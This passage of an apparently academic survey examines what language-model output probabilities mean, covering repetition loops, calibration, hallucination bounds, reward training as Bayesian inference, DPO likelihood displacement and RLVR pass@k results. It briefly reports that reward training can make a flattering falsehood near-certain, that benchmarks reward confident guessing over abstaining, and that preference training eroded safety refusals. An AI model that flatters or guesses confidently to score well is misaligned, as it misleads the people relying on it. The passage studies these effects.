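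The fault, then, lies partly in how a model gets into a loop. Only 0.02% of the sentences in Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia data repeated the previous sentence, so the log loss depends very little on what a model does after a repetition. They trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it unless the sentence's probability fell with each repetition. Loops became much rarer and perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse, which suggests that the original training had left this behaviour largely unconstrained.

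Larger models escape repetition loops more easily. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times, and let GPT-2 continue. With top-p sampling, the smallest model kept repeating in 54% of cases and the largest in 27%. Their method reduced these figures to 37% and 12%, so some of the repetition occurred because top-p had removed every token that would have ended the loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites research in which smaller models were more likely to fall back on repetition when uncertain.

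But scale does not remove the reinforcement itself. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating a sentence ten times greatly raised its probability in every model tested, including Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The effect also appears in recent speech models that listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that inserting the word "purple" into a conversation made two such models repeat it, and that they repeated it more often when it was inserted more times.

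### The objection from next-token calibration

Models look well calibrated in their next-token predictions, where errors should be visible if training distorts the distribution this much. Even label smoothing, which makes empty translations more likely, improves translation models' calibration scores.

Part of the answer is that these scores miss the relevant errors. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) explains that the usual calibration score uses only the most likely token, so it can improve even while a model gives bad translations too much probability. Testing every token would hardly help. If a model spreads 1% of its probability over 10,000 bad tokens at each step, each one's probability is too high by only one in a million, which is too little to notice. Yet 87% of 200-token samples would contain at least one bad token.

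Calibration tests also normally use human text as the context. Cao and colleagues found the largest gaps late in the models' own texts, where small errors had accumulated. So a model can give nearly correct probabilities for the next token of a news article and still be unable to write such an article by plain sampling.

This reply has limits. The 87% includes every text with a bad token, even if the model recovers and the text is readable apart from an occasional odd word. The rising entropy is evidence that base models don't fully recover, but the larger ones drift noticeably less on code. Compounding also can't explain why an empty translation gets the highest probability, since one misjudged end marker is enough to cause that. Finally, the reply concerns exact wording. Two samples can differ in wording and still reach the same answer, so a model that fails this test might still pass one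 of semantic calibration.

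## The view that the model is accurate about text, not about truth

On this view, a model's probabilities are roughly right about what people write, but not necessarily about what is true. People write false things, so a model could match human text perfectly and still give wrong answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) credits Lin and colleagues with the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that come from false statements in the training text.

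Log loss rewards a model for reproducing such errors, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If 10% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a myth, a model that gave the myth a probability of 0.01 would answer correctly more often than one that gave it 0.1, but its loss would be higher.

### Three things a probability could mean

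Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often misread a model's probabilities because they have not decided which of three distributions they want. The completion distribution describes how often text like the prompt continues in each way. Training on existing text estimates this distribution, which is the right target for a program that continues stories. The response distribution describes how likely a model should be to give each reply if it is supposed to give the best one. The event distribution describes how likely the events in the text are to happen.

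Their example is a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers mention heads in 75% of their reports (both numbers are invented).

| Distribution | Question it answers | Probability of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | How do texts about this coin continue? | 0.75 |
| Response | What is the best guess about the next toss? | 1 |
| Event | How often does the coin land heads? | 0.60 |

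The 1 in the table follows from the goal of being right as often as possible. Someone who guesses heads with probability $q$ is right with probability

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

The guesser's accuracy is highest at $q = 1$, where it always answers "heads" and is right 60% of the time. If it instead answers "heads" 60% of the time, to match the coin, it is right only 52% of the time. Moving probability to the most likely answer also never lowers accuracy when there are more than two possible answers. A model that always answers "heads" may therefore be performing well, but nobody can recover the coin's 60% chance of heads from the model's output probabilities.

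The training text may consist of guesses by people who know the coin favors heads but have not seen the toss. Sensible writers will all guess heads, and a model trained on their guesses with ordinary log loss would learn to put all its probability on heads, even without reward training. So phrasing a prompt as a question can concentrate a model's probabilities, because questions tend to precede definite answers.

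Wagner and Abend use the distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Hu and Levy, who compared models' next-word predictions after "The keys to the cabinet" with their answers when asked which word was most likely to come next. Hu and Levy expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities both times. But if 70% of such sentences continued with "are", a perfect model should give "are" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and close to 1 as the answer to the question, because it is the one best answer.

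### Low temperature as a vote among writers

In another of Wagner and Abend's examples, a model's answers to "Is Earth flat or round?" match a survey of American adults, with 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure. Plain sampling would produce text defending a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly in a completely confident tone. Greedy decoding acts like a vote among the writers of the training text, so it would always answer "round".

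Whether the vote helps depends on what mistakes the writers make. The table assumes that each answer is a single token and that the model has learned exactly how often the writers give each answer.

| Writers | Plain sampling is right | Temperature 0.5 is right | Greedy decoding is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% right, 40% split evenly among four different errors | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one misconception | 40% | 31% | 0% |

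Greedy decoding can give the correct answer even when most writers are wrong. If 30% of writers are right and the others split evenly among seven errors, it always gives the correct answer. For longer answers, greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which can produce an answer that few writers would give. Self-consistency avoids this by sampling several responses and choosing the most common final answer.

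A majority answer can also be more likely to be true than its share of the vote. Wagner and Abend point out that if many judges err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 0.6 would accurately predict how often judges give that answer, but greatly understate the chance that it is true. If the judges all learned the same myth, 0.6 could instead be far too high.

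In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used chess to test the helpful kind of vote. They define transcendence as a model outperforming every expert it learned to imitate. A perfect imitator cannot do this by plain sampling if each expert is equally likely to supply any training example, because its average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures allow transcendence exactly when the imitator's most probable choices outscore the best expert.

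That can happen when two experts have different strengths. Suppose every problem has ten options, and each expert always chooses correctly on the half of the problems where the other picks at random. Each expert is right 55% of the time, and so is plain sampling from a model of both. But on every problem, the model gives the correct option a probability of 55% and each wrong option 5%, so greedy decoding is always right.

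Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model's training data included only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the rules or the position on the board. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable next character, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

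Lower temperatures mainly prevented occasional blunders. In games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves on which it chose Stockfish's preferred move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players under the 1500 cap varied their moves less than those under the lower caps. A weak player's mistakes may be close to random, while stronger players may share the same gaps in their understanding, which voting can't correct. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure of diversity leaves out most middlegame positions because nearly all of them are unique. The results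 would also look the same if models of this size could not learn to play much above 1500.

Low temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The voting account predicts that lower temperatures do harm when a misconception is widely shared, but none of these tests covers such a case. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

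### Why error-free training text still leads to false statements

Some facts appear in no text the model has seen. Kalai and Vempala show that such gaps lead to hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, even if everything in the training text is true. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. Suppose 20% of the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch mentioned only once.

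1. A classic estimate by Good and Turing takes the share of items seen exactly once as the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of future reports will therefore describe lunches that are missing from the training text.
2. A model that is calibrated to such reports has to put about 20% of its probability on lunches it has not seen.
3. Nothing in the training text shows which unseen lunches really happened, and imaginary lunches vastly outnumber real ones.
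4. Nearly all of the 20% therefore falls on false reports.

Calibration here applies to pieces of information, not to strings. If $g(y)$ is the probability that the model generates the piece of information $y$, and $p(y)$ is its probability in the source of the training text, the model is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The theorem makes four assumptions. Each document contains at most one such piece of information, the training text contains no errors, false statements far outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For $n$ training documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

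$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bound covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since it can learn the rules. They also see none for it to invent titles of academic papers, since most real titles appear many times in the training text. Models did invent such titles, so those errors must have another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

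Calibration turns out not to be essential. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and there are at most $K$ facts among $|U|$ unseen statements, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{hallucination rate}] \ge \text{innovation} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

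If there were a million unseen statements for every fact, a model that made new statements 5% of the time would hallucinate almost 5% of the time, whether or not it was calibrated. More training text would not help if the model kept making new statements, though a model can avoid the problem by repeating only what it has read. Das and Srivastava also close a gap in Kalai and Vempala's work. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to keep one of their results from becoming trivial for a large enough corpus.

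Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, which is consistent with the inequality.

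### From judging answers to producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It compares generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. In the judging test, half the examples are valid answers from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. The model accepts every answer to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

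Its mistakes in this test limit how rarely it can generate errors:

- Each error that it wrongly accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors it accepts is therefore less than the probability with which it generates them.
- Let $\delta$ be the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of accepted answers. The share of valid answers that the model rejects is then at most $\delta$ more than the probability that it generates a rejected answer. Such an answer is either an error or one of $|V|$ valid answers, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

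Adding the two parts gives the inequality. With prompts, the counts become the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of errors for any prompt $c$:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{judging error rate} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is about 0.005. If the training text always gives a date and the model cannot tell which one is right, it can judge no better than chance. Its error rate when answering is then at least $0.99 - \delta$. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality because that model's $\delta$ is 1.

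Training on existing text tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of all the accepted answers up or down together could reduce the model's log loss. The result therefore applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable for other systems.

They also derive a version of the earlier bound for facts that follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. If $s$ is the share of $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

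$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound for birthdays is about 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million. The errors need not concern the people whose birthdays appear once. The share of such people is used to estimate how often questions will concern people whose birthdays never appear. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps this contrast between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors in training on text, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

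Wagner and Abend object to the use of calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. They argue that a model meant to be accurate should always give its best answer, not spread its replies in proportion to its confidence. This is a fair objection to calibration as a goal for chatbots, but it doesn't affect the theorem's account of base models. Always giving the best answer also helps little with arbitrary facts, since a model that does so for an unknown birthday will still be wrong 364 times out of 365.

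A more serious limit, as Das and Srivastava point out, is that Kalai and Vempala's framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it. Under this definition, a popular myth counts as a fact and a correct deduction that nobody would write down counts as a hallucination. The theorems therefore do not cover falsehoods that a model imitates from its training text. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out inferring new facts from known ones.

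### Could a good predictor of text report the truth when asked?

The main objection to the view that models are accurate only about text is that predicting text well includes predicting textbooks, corrected exams and careful reference works. To predict correct answers to questions it has not seen, a model would need some way of working them out. A suitable prompt might then make it use that ability, even if most of its training text is careless.

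Wagner and Abend describe how a prompt could have this effect. Let $f$ be a way of producing answers, such as repeating folklore or consulting the evidence. Given a prompt $x$,

$$P(f \mid x) \propto P(f)\,P(x \mid f).$$

Suppose that 20% of writers are careful and the rest are careless, and that a careful writer answers a hard question correctly with probability 0.9 and a careless writer with probability 0.3. If the prompt already contains two correct answers to hard questions, the chance that the writer is careful rises from 20% to 69%. Instruction training changes $P(f \mid x)$ directly, while reward training changes $P(f)$.

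Some evidence suggests that such changes work. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training led models to repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Following the majority of writers wouldn't correct these errors, so the post-trained models are doing more than repeating the most popular answer. But the studies don't show whether post-training draws on what the base model had already inferred or supplies the corrections itself.

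Counting letters is a clearer case of inference. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 failed because it was the weaker model, not because it lacked information.

A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, if its training text doesn't contain it. The best it can do is detect that it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

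This is only one question, but a larger test also found that many models fail to abstain even when they are allowed to. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to assign 200 invented species of microbes to "knowledge groups" and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. In 33.6% of the 11,399 replies, a model assigned a group to a species that does not exist. The rate varied from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-5 declined 97.5% of the time. Every model received the same instruction, so the differences must come from the models. Llama's high rate also shows that instruction training does not guarantee that a model will abstain. However, a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score, and an invented name may be easier to recognise than a real species that the model knows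 too little about.

How developers test their models may discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest refusal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* recommends penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. In the paper's version, the instructions state a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is nine points, so a model that has a probability $p$ of being right gains from answering only if

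$$p - 9(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.9.$$

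## The view that the probabilities describe a way of responding, not beliefs

A chatbot may answer an unsafe request with "I can't help with that" 95% of the time. The 95% is how often the model refuses, not a degree of belief in anything. On this view, the same is true of all a post-trained model's probabilities, even when the output is a factual claim. A base model's probabilities at least estimate how often people write each continuation, whereas reward training teaches the model to produce outputs that score well.

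### What reward training aims at

Maximising reward alone would leave a model with only its highest-scoring output, a result that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which reward training made outputs less fluent or less varied. If $P_0$ is the model before reward training, $P$ the model after it and $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, training with the usual penalty for leaving the original model maximises

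$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(P \,\|\, P_0).$$

A large $\beta$ makes it expensive to move away from $P_0$. The best possible $P$ follows in three steps.

1. Write both terms as one sum over outputs:
$$J(P) = -\beta \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$
2. The denominator does not add up to 1 over all outputs. Call its total $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:
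$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$
3. The objective then becomes
$$J(P) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(P \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}).$$

The first term does not depend on $P$, and the divergence is zero only when $P = P_{\text{new}}$. The optimum is therefore $P_{\text{new}}$, which is the old probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 10% and a wrong one with probability 90%. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The right answer's weight is $0.1 \times e^4$, or 5.46, and the wrong answer's is still 0.9, so the right answer's new probability is $5.46/6.36$, or about 86%. Other values of $\beta$ give other results:

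| $\beta$ | New probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

This is the strongest argument for the view. The original model, the question and the reward are the same in every row, and only the developer's choice of $\beta$ differs. The 86% therefore can't measure how well the model's information supports the answer, unless the developer chose $\beta$ for that purpose.

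Training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards. If $\Delta$ is positive, this factor grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest reward. If a flattering falsehood has the highest reward, the probability that the model outputs it approaches one.

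When $\Delta$ is zero, the factor is 1, so outputs with equal rewards keep their old ratio. A model can therefore be certain of an answer while varying its wording. This also limits the view, because if the reward doesn't distinguish between two answers, the optimum preserves whatever information the original model's relative probabilities carried about them. In practice, training adjusts weights that all outputs share, so it can shift these ratios too.

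### Why decoding matters less after reward training

Filtering the original model's samples can produce the same distribution as reward training, which builds the filter into the model. In the example, the filter would keep every right answer and $e^{-4}$ (1.8%) of the wrong ones, and draw again after each rejection. Of the answers it kept, 86% would be right.

The reward applies to whole outputs, so it can penalise an incoherent sample as well as an empty one. Suppose 87% of a base model's plain samples contain a token that spoils them and receive a reward of 0, while the rest receive 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimum would produce good text in 89% of plain samples, without truncation. Real training falls short of the optimum, and the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested still looped under greedy decoding.

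The logarithm of the formula shows how reward and probability are related:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y) = \log P_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

In a large set of plain samples from the new model, the left side averages close to minus the model's entropy. The average log-probability under the old model and the average reward divided by $\beta$ must then add up to roughly a constant, so a set with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the old model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. In large sets, each of the two averages also tends to settle near a fixed value, so the researchers used different decoding methods to get a wider range of averages.

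They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to be helpful and generated 2,000 texts under each of 25 combinations of truncation method and temperature. They then resampled these texts into 50,000 large collections. Across collections, the correlation between average reward and average log-probability under the old model was −0.93. More probable individual texts, however, tended to earn higher rewards, with a rank correlation of +0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses among groups. Because all 50,000 collections come from the same 25 sets of texts, the −0.93 is weaker evidence than the number of collections suggests.

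At a temperature of 1, every truncation method lowered the average reward compared with plain sampling, and higher temperatures raised it. With GPT-2, by contrast, truncation improved the text. The result fits the idea that reward-trained models need less help from decoding. However, the scores came from the reward model used in training, not from readers.

### When training lowers the preferred answer's probability

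Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Training can widen this gap while lowering both probabilities. If the preferred response falls from 0.60 to 0.10 and the rejected one from 0.30 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 10, but the total probability of all other responses also rises, from 0.10 to 0.89.

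*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Earlier work had attributed it to causes such as limited model capacity or responses with many tokens, but Razin and colleagues produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest falls in probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
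| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, much of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

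This happens because the output layer scores each token using a vector of weights, and training pushes the network's summary of the context in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. As a simplified example, suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and let the vectors be single numbers: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $-1 - (-2) = 1$, which points towards "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, moving the summary two units in this direction changes them to 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", as intended, but the model usually outputs "Yes".

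For longer responses, displacement also depends on how similar the network's internal states are for the two responses. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of these states over the preferred and rejected response, Razin and colleagues score a pair by

$$\langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

Models trained on higher-scoring groups of pairs consistently showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict displacement.

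This can undo safety training. One experiment used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary log loss on the preferred response also prevented it but raised refusal rates less.

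Later work also attributes displacement to the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which proposes a modified training method, finds displacement on test data as well and identifies pairs of responses with similar meanings as the cause. Such pairs are common because developers often collect several models' responses to the same prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step raises a response's probability when the response wins more comparisons than the model currently implies. A response that appears in no pair gets no such signal, so the data doesn't prevent displaced probability from moving to it.

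Displacement is good evidence against reading these probabilities as beliefs. The probability OLMo gave to "No" fell to 0.01, even though the only new information in its training was that "No" was the better answer. Displacement also shows that the formula for the optimum does not describe all preference training in practice.

### Whether reward training loses correct answers

If reward training selects a way of responding, it may also discard answers that the original model could produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

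The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

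Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes models find known solutions more reliably but adds no new reasoning. The original model gave the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own more probable ones, though they tested only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the whole pass@k curve. For 24 of 25 very hard school problems that one original model solved, at least one of its solutions had correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success.

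The formula predicts a different result. With rewards of 1 and 0, a success rate of $p$ becomes $q$, where

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The success rate rises on every problem, so the original model should never overtake the trained one. Real training, however, uses only a few attempts per problem. With eight attempts, a problem with a 1% success rate yields no correct solution 92% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to such problems and reports that a method designed to preserve rare correct solutions beats GRPO, a standard training algorithm, at both low and high $k$. Many developers also drop the penalty. When Yue and colleagues restored a small one, pass@1 stayed similar and pass@128 fell sharply.

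#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirms the pass@k pattern but disputes the measure. When an attempt counts only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scores higher than the original, especially on AIME 2025, a contest held after the original model's training data ended. This objection is strongest for mathematics, where guessing can succeed, but Yue and colleagues also found the pass@k pattern in code, which has to pass tests.

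Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions the statistics. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars can't show that two curves really cross. Yang applied a test that covers all values of $k$ at once to nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one model showed a crossing, narrowly, and that result did not survive correction for multiple tests. But the tests often had little power. For one model, the test would have detected a loss of the estimated size only 21% of the time.

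Length limits also distort the comparison, because original models write longer answers and run out of tokens more often. Yang therefore tested four models on 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit. The table gives the trained model's lead in percentage points.

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Supported crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
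| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The loss therefore occurs in some models but not all, and it is concentrated in a few problems. ProRL's original model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Performance on hard problems improved on average, but on 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. They usually still failed when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from.

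Yang explains the difference with a version of the formula in which training also sharpens the original distribution. As in the vote among writers, sharpening favours a shared error over scattered ones. Suppose the right answer is a single text with a probability of 10%. Squaring the original probabilities and using $\beta = 1$ lowers this to 3% if one wrong text has the other 90%, but raises it to 75% if 90 wrong texts have 1% each.

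*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a more general reason for such losses. In its model, training shifts probability among strategies that many problems share. Once strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The improvement reported for preserving rare solutions is consistent with this, because it is an improvement over another training method, not over the original model on every problem.

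The problems on which a trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer matter most for interpreting the probabilities. On one of them, ProRL's success rate fell from 11% to zero, even though the original model could solve it. A trained model's confidence in such an answer reflects what training reinforced, not better evidence.

### The case for reading the result as a belief

Korbak and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They point out that $P_{\text{new}}$ has exactly the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and the evidence is that the output is good, an event they write as $O = 1$:

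$$P(y \mid O = 1) \propto P_0(y)\, P(O = 1 \mid y), \qquad P(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

They assume that rewards are never positive, so that the likelihood cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ensures this without changing $P_{\text{new}}$. In the earlier example, the likelihoods become 1 for the right answer and 0.018 for the wrong one. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1.8% of wrong ones, then 86% is the probability that an accepted answer is right. The dependence on $\beta$ is then not arbitrary, because $\beta$ reflects how reliable the checker is.

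Korbak and colleagues also argue that this reading explains why the method works. Maximising reward without the penalty damages a model, while other methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without maximising any reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference.

The mathematics is sound, but reading the 86% as a belief about the answer requires much more:

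- The original model's 10% must itself be a reasonable degree of belief, although it may only reflect how often people write the answer.
- The reward divided by $\beta$ must be the logarithm of a real likelihood. Developers usually choose $\beta$ to balance reward against fluency, not to match a measured error rate.
- "Good" must mean true. If raters also reward politeness or brevity, the result is a belief about which output they would approve of.
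- Training must include the penalty and come close to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early.

Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say that it does not explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. Models often lose calibration after post-training, which suggests that at least one of the conditions usually fails.

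Repeated training makes the second condition harder to meet. If a developer takes the model that gives the answer 86% probability and trains it again with the same reward and $\beta$, the probability rises to 99.7%, whereas a Bayesian would not update twice on the same check.

The evidence also exists only during training. Nobody has checked the answer to a new question, so the model's probability can be a posterior only if the network has learned to predict the result of a check.

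## Whether models rank correct answers above wrong ones

If a model had learned to predict whether an answer would pass a check, it would tend to give its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones. The four views differ on when this should happen.

If the only problem is choosing the most probable text, the probability of a single text is a poor guide because good answers share their probability among many wordings. Adding up the probabilities of all texts that give the same answer should work better. If training distorts the distribution, mild sharpening should help by removing bad tokens, while strong sharpening should expose faults such as a wrong probability for the end marker. If the model's probabilities accurately reflect what people write but not what is true, likelier answers should be right where writers make scattered errors and wrong where they share a misconception.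 If a post-trained model's probabilities describe a way of responding, the ranking should depend on what training rewarded, and it could change without any new information about the question.

### Sharpening whole texts

One test is to shift probability toward the texts that are already most probable and see whether accuracy rises. The power distribution does this by raising every sequence probability to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescaling:

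$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

If one text is three times as probable as another, it becomes 81 times as probable at $\alpha = 4$.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, describe a case where this helps. The right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, but the wrong ones together have more probability. This was so for the writers of whom 30% were right and the rest split evenly among seven errors. Plain sampling from a model of these writers is wrong 70% of the time. If each answer is a single text, the fourth power gives the right one a probability of

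$$\frac{0.3^4}{0.3^4 + 7 \times 0.1^4} = \frac{0.0081}{0.0088} \approx 92\%.$$

If one wrong answer had 40% and three others had 10% each, the right answer would instead fall from 30% to 24%.

Zenn and Geiping give a formula that covers both cases. For any property $f$ of a text,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_\alpha}\bigl(f(y), \log P(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

Let $f$ be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so that its average is the accuracy $A$. The formula becomes

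$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} = A(1-A)\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}}),$$

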